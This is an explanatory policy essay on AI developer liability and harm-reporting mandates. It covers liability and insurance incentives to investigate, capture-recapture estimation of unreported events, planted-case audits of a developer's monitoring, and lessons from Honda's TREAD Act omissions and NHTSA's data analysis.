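Ramakrishnan suggests several ways in which legislators could add penalties to ordinary damages. In each case, somebody must first have successfully sued the developer or shown that it wrongfully caused harm:

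- The developer would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not employed competent, independent outsiders to investigate such risks periodically.
- After a catastrophe, its directors and senior officers would be personally liable if the company had not employed such investigators.
- They could also be liable if the company had failed to use a precaution that a comparable developer used, and that precaution might have prevented the catastrophe.

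The first proposal is close to the two fines that Pfaff and Sanchirico recommend, because it makes ignorance more expensive than investigation. The second is fairly easy for a court to check, because a contract with an outside investigator is more visible than the effort of the company's own staff. But both depend on a successful lawsuit. If no depressed user can prove causation, the court never considers extra damages.

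Ramakrishnan doubts that any such changes would be enough to offset liability's tendency to discourage investigation. He also worries about harms too large for a developer to pay for. Once a company faces damages greater than its assets, it has nothing more to lose, and it may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Damages for a small rise in depression are unlikely to bankrupt a large developer, but multiplying them enough to deter ignorance could raise them beyond what it can pay.

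His preference for a legal duty to investigate is a change of view. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because people understood AI safety so poorly, and that courts should regulate AI through liability. He now thinks the emergence of highly dangerous capabilities has made that approach inadequate.

### The case for relying on liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, has more confidence in liability and favours making it strict. Weil argues that if a model's harmful behaviour emerges in ways that nobody can yet predict, victims may be unable to prove negligence because they can't identify a precaution that would have prevented it. Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence and make the developer consider whether to release the model at all.

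Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can already find it careless to release a model with such a risk. He found no AI lawsuit in which a developer argued in its defence that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

Liability has other advantages over a list of required studies. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and a general threat of damages leaves them to decide where to look. Lawsuits can also expose internal documents and bring bad publicity. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that companies fear harm to their reputation more than having to pay damages. These arguments are strong for harms that people can recognise, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, but weaker for harms that never lead to a lawsuit.

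Punitive damages, which Weil also supports, could in theory make the developer pay for the untraceable cases through the traceable ones. Suppose ten of the 1,000 depressed users have transcripts that prove their claims. Multiplying their damages by 100 would make the developer pay $100 million, the cost of all 1,000 cases. But a court would have to know that the other 990 victims existed. The developer could also avoid these damages by preventing only the alarming conversations, while the bland replies kept harming the other 990.

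### What insurers can add

Liability insurers could make monitoring a condition of cover, offer discounts for independent audits, and pool claims from many developers. Pooling can reveal patterns that no single company sees, as it did when an analyst at State Farm noticed the Firestone tyre failures. Compulsory insurance would also ensure some money was available if a small developer became insolvent.

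But an insurer benefits from monitoring only if monitoring reduces the claims the insurer pays. Suppose a policy covers all of the chatbot developer's liability for harm in the original example. The insurer would then prefer that the developer not look. It expects to pay $6 million if the developer doesn't look, but $10 million if the developer looks and repairs the $100 million harm, because the $50 million harm is then easier to prove.

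Under the two penalties that Pfaff and Sanchirico propose, and assuming that insurance can cover them, the insurer would instead prefer the developer to look. It would expect to pay $30 million if the developer stayed ignorant and $10 million if the developer looked. It could use part of the $20 million saving to cover the developer's expected investigation and repair costs of $11 million. Insurance can therefore strengthen whichever incentive the liability rule creates, including an incentive to stay ignorant.

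Insurers also set their prices using past claims, and untraceable harms produce none, so an insurer has no record showing that one developer's chatbot causes more depression than another's. It can refuse to cover a risk it doesn't understand. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An exclusion leaves the developer to pay for any harm that victims can prove, but it removes an outside party that might have insisted on audits.

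## Checking whether a mandate makes developers look

A regulator that orders developers to monitor their models needs a way to tell whether they do. The number of harmful events they report is not enough, because it rises both when harm grows and when more of it is discovered. Counts in public incident databases have the same problem.

Suppose 2,000 people a year injure themselves by following a chatbot's medical advice, and the developer reports 200 of these injuries. The developer will report 400 if the number of injuries doubles, or if that number stays the same and its monitoring catches twice as many.

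Other measures can separate the two:

| Measure | Harm doubles | Monitoring becomes twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 400 | 400 |
| Share of events found by outsiders that the developer had also reported | Stays at 10% | Rises to 20% |
| Rate of dangerous advice in a random sample of conversations | Doubles | No change |
| Time from event to detection | Little change | Usually falls |
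| Share of reports that concern minor events | Little change | Usually rises |

The random sample works only if reviewers apply the same instructions every year, and someone other than the developer should draw it.

Counts based on news stories are a poor substitute for mandatory reports. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report in California. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they used each source to judge which phase the risk had reached, the results matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

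### Estimating how many events went unreported

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking what fraction of a second catch is marked. Capture-recapture applies the same reasoning to two lists of events.

Suppose the developer reports 200 injuries, a group of hospitals independently finds 150, and 15 appear on both lists. The developer therefore reported 15 of the 150 injuries that the hospitals found, or 10%. If it reported the same share of all injuries, the total is:

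200 × 150 ÷ 15 = 2,000

The two lists together contain 335 different injuries, so about 1,665 are on neither. The estimate is rough because only 15 injuries appear on both lists. Allowing for chance, the developer's true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 16%, and the total from about 1,250 to 3,300.

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, so that an event on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. It also assumes that the inspector matches events correctly and that both lists cover the same kinds of event. Each failure biases the result in a predictable direction:

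| Problem | Estimated total | Developer's estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage brings the same events to both sources | Too low | Too high |
| People who complain to the developer don't tell the hospital about the chatbot | Too high | Too low |
| The inspector misses true matches | Too high | Too low |
| The inspector matches events that are really different | Too low | Too high |
| The lists cover different countries, periods or types of harm | Too high | Too low |

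Severe events cause a less obvious problem, because both sources are more likely to find them. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 injuries are severe. The developer reports 160 severe injuries and 40 mild ones, while the hospitals find 120 severe and 30 mild. Even if the sources are otherwise independent, about 48 severe injuries and perhaps one mild one will appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 610, which implies that the developer reported a third of all injuries. Analysing the severe injuries separately gives the correct figure of 400, but the overlap among mild injuries is too small to estimate their number in the same way.

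Matching also requires good records. Babic and colleagues found that 32% of the reports on AI medical devices had no event date, and none had a location. Both sources must count repeated failures the same way, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

### Testing the monitoring when nobody can recognise the harm

Capture-recapture can't count a kind of event that can't be identified in either source. In the example of the chatbot with 10 million users, an inspector could compare hospital records with a survey of users and estimate that 11,000 users had a serious depressive episode. But neither list would show which 1,000 cases the chatbot had caused, so the inspector couldn't estimate that number from the overlap and would need a population study.

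An auditor can still plant cases with known answers to test whether the developer's monitoring would detect a problem. The US government tests airport security this way. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

For a chatbot, the auditor could open 100 accounts and hold conversations that contain specified warning signs. Some signs should be obvious, while others should develop over several months. The auditor would then count how many conversations the software flagged, how many a person reviewed, and how many led to the right response. If the monitoring caught 80 of the 100, its true detection rate for such cases would probably be between 71% and 87%. The auditor should also hold harmless conversations, because a system that flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

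The same idea can test a search for diffuse harm. An auditor could take a copy of the linked usage and health records, add enough artificial depression diagnoses to raise the rate among users by 10%, and see whether the developer's analysts find the increase. If they miss it, their past failure to find a harm of that size is not reassuring.

Planted cases measure how well a developer detects harm, not how much harm occurs. They may also exaggerate how well the monitoring works, since an auditor can only plant problems that somebody has thought of. The developer must not know in advance which accounts are artificial, but the auditor has to identify them afterwards so that they don't distort the real figures.

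### Honda's unreported deaths and injuries

In January 2015 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) announced that Honda would pay $70 million for breaking the early-warning rules that Congress ordered in the TREAD Act. Honda had failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014, and certain warranty claims. It had reported 1,144 death and injury claims over almost the same period, so about 60% were missing. The penalty for each of the two failures was $35 million, the legal maximum, so Honda's penalty for the missing death and injury claims was about $20,000 per claim.

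Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) attributes 431 of the omissions to data entry and coding. The reporting software skipped any file without a date in the field for written claims. Staff often opened a file after a phone call and left that field blank even when a letter arrived later. Klein (2014) explains in *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* that the software also dropped a claim if an employee chose the general heading "brakes" instead of a more detailed entry, because nobody had linked the heading to one of the regulator's categories.

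The other 1,298 omissions came from Honda's narrow definition of "notice." Carmakers had to report any notice they received blaming a death or injury on a possible defect. Honda didn't count a document, such as a police report, if its own investigator had obtained it. Under that definition, a company could investigate a death, collect evidence of a defect in its own car and still have nothing to report.

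In about January 2012, two NHTSA employees compared Honda's list of injuries from faulty Takata airbags with its early-warning reports and found that about half a dozen incidents were missing from the reports. Honda promised to look into the omissions but never gave NHTSA a full explanation. That March, Honda told staff to record all new injury claims as written, which fixed most of the problem for later claims, but it did not report the old ones. NHTSA took no enforcement action until Honda disclosed the omissions in October 2014.

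Klein looked for signs that Honda had hidden the claims on purpose. The same blank fields appeared in files on pressure washers and outboard motors, which the rules didn't cover. The missing claims involved many different faults, and their distribution across models roughly matched sales. These checks make it unlikely that Honda used the blank fields to hide one particular defect. However, Klein's law firm already worked for Honda, and his checks don't explain why the company left the old claims unreported for more than two years. He suggests everyone may have thought somebody else was dealing with them.

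Honda's low count of incidents was a clue that it was underreporting them. According to Claims Journal (2014), Honda said its count was lower than other carmakers' largely because it left out claims made by phone or in person. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Honda to file the missing reports, pay for two outside audits, and let the public see the results. Honda could not withhold the results as confidential legal advice.

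### How the regulator used the data

Even complete reports would have achieved little without proper analysis. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that NHTSA had never used its power to inspect carmakers' early-warning records. The head of its defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system". NHTSA's requests for the documents behind the reported counts fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014. Staff said some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire".

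NHTSA ran statistical tests on the counts without establishing what results to expect if there were no defects, so it couldn't distinguish a warning from random variation. The staff who interpreted the results had no training in statistics. One employee did the initial screening of consumer complaints, about 330 a day, and set aside about 90% of them.

These weaknesses affected the GM ignition switch case. In 2007, NHTSA as well as GM received the Wisconsin trooper's report that linked the switch to the airbag failure. GM had classified the crash as involving none of the listed components. Two NHTSA employees read the supporting documents, but neither recorded the link.

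By November 2016 NHTSA had carried out 12 of the audit's 17 recommendations, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016). Its staff now had to compare early-warning reports with other safety data every quarter, the kind of check that had exposed Honda's omissions. But NHTSA had concluded that its early-warning data were not good enough to show which test results were statistically significant. Delays also continued, and a later audit found that 26 of 27 defect investigations had missed the agency's own deadlines (Insurance Journal, 2023).

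After twenty years of collecting the data, NHTSA concluded in *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) that total counts of complaints and field reports were the least effective part of the system and a heavy burden on manufacturers. It found that individual death and injury claims and copies of detailed field reports were among the most useful. An AI regulator could likewise require individual reports instead of total counts for harms that an investigator can trace in a single case, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment.

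### Medical device reports that arrive late

A company with a duty to report can also file its reports so late that they lose much of their value. US medical device manufacturers generally must report an event within 30 days of learning of it. In a 2025 *BMJ* paper, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days, 4.5% took between one and six months, and 9% took longer. The remaining 15% or so had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

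These figures measure the delay after a company learns of an event, so a company that avoids learning of events can appear to report on time. A rule for AI should therefore require four dates: when the harm occurred, when the developer's systems first recorded a sign of it, when an employee recognised it, and when the developer reported it. A long gap between the second and third dates would suggest that nobody was reading the alerts.

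Late reports can also be a sign of improvement. A company that reviews its old complaints will file many late reports at once, as Honda had to do. To encourage such reviews, a regulator could penalise companies less for late reports they find themselves than for ones an inspector finds.

### Warning signs in AI reporting

Each of the following signs gives an inspector a reason to ask for specific records, but none proves that a developer is avoiding its duties.

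| Warning sign | What an inspector would ask for | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms of similar size have very different report rates | Reports per million users for each type of use; detection settings; results on the same planted cases | One model is safer, its users are less vulnerable, or the other firm collects more data |
| A firm defines reportable events narrowly | Every version of the definition, with dates; a random sample of events the firm decided not to report | The law is unclear, or the firm is leaving out duplicates and trivial events |
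| Reports follow press coverage | The first alert, complaint or staff message about each event | The evidence was on a customer's system, or the coverage prompted victims to come forward |
| The firm starts deleting logs sooner | The decision and who approved it; lawsuits and safety findings at the time; what the firm still keeps | A privacy law required the change, or a court order to keep data had expired |
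| Monitoring staff fall while usage grows | Staff hours and computing budget per million conversations; unread alerts; planted-case results before and after the cuts | Better software does the work, or the staff moved to another team or a contractor |

To investigate the first sign, an inspector could plant the same 100 cases at both firms. Suppose the firms have the same number of users, but Firm A reports 200 events and Firm B reports 20. If A's monitoring catches 80 of the planted cases and B's catches 20, weaker detection could explain a fourfold difference in their reports. The actual difference is tenfold, which leaves a factor of 2.5 unexplained. B's model may be safer, or B may detect events and decide not to report them. The inspector could find out by reviewing a random sample of the real alerts that B closed without filing a report.
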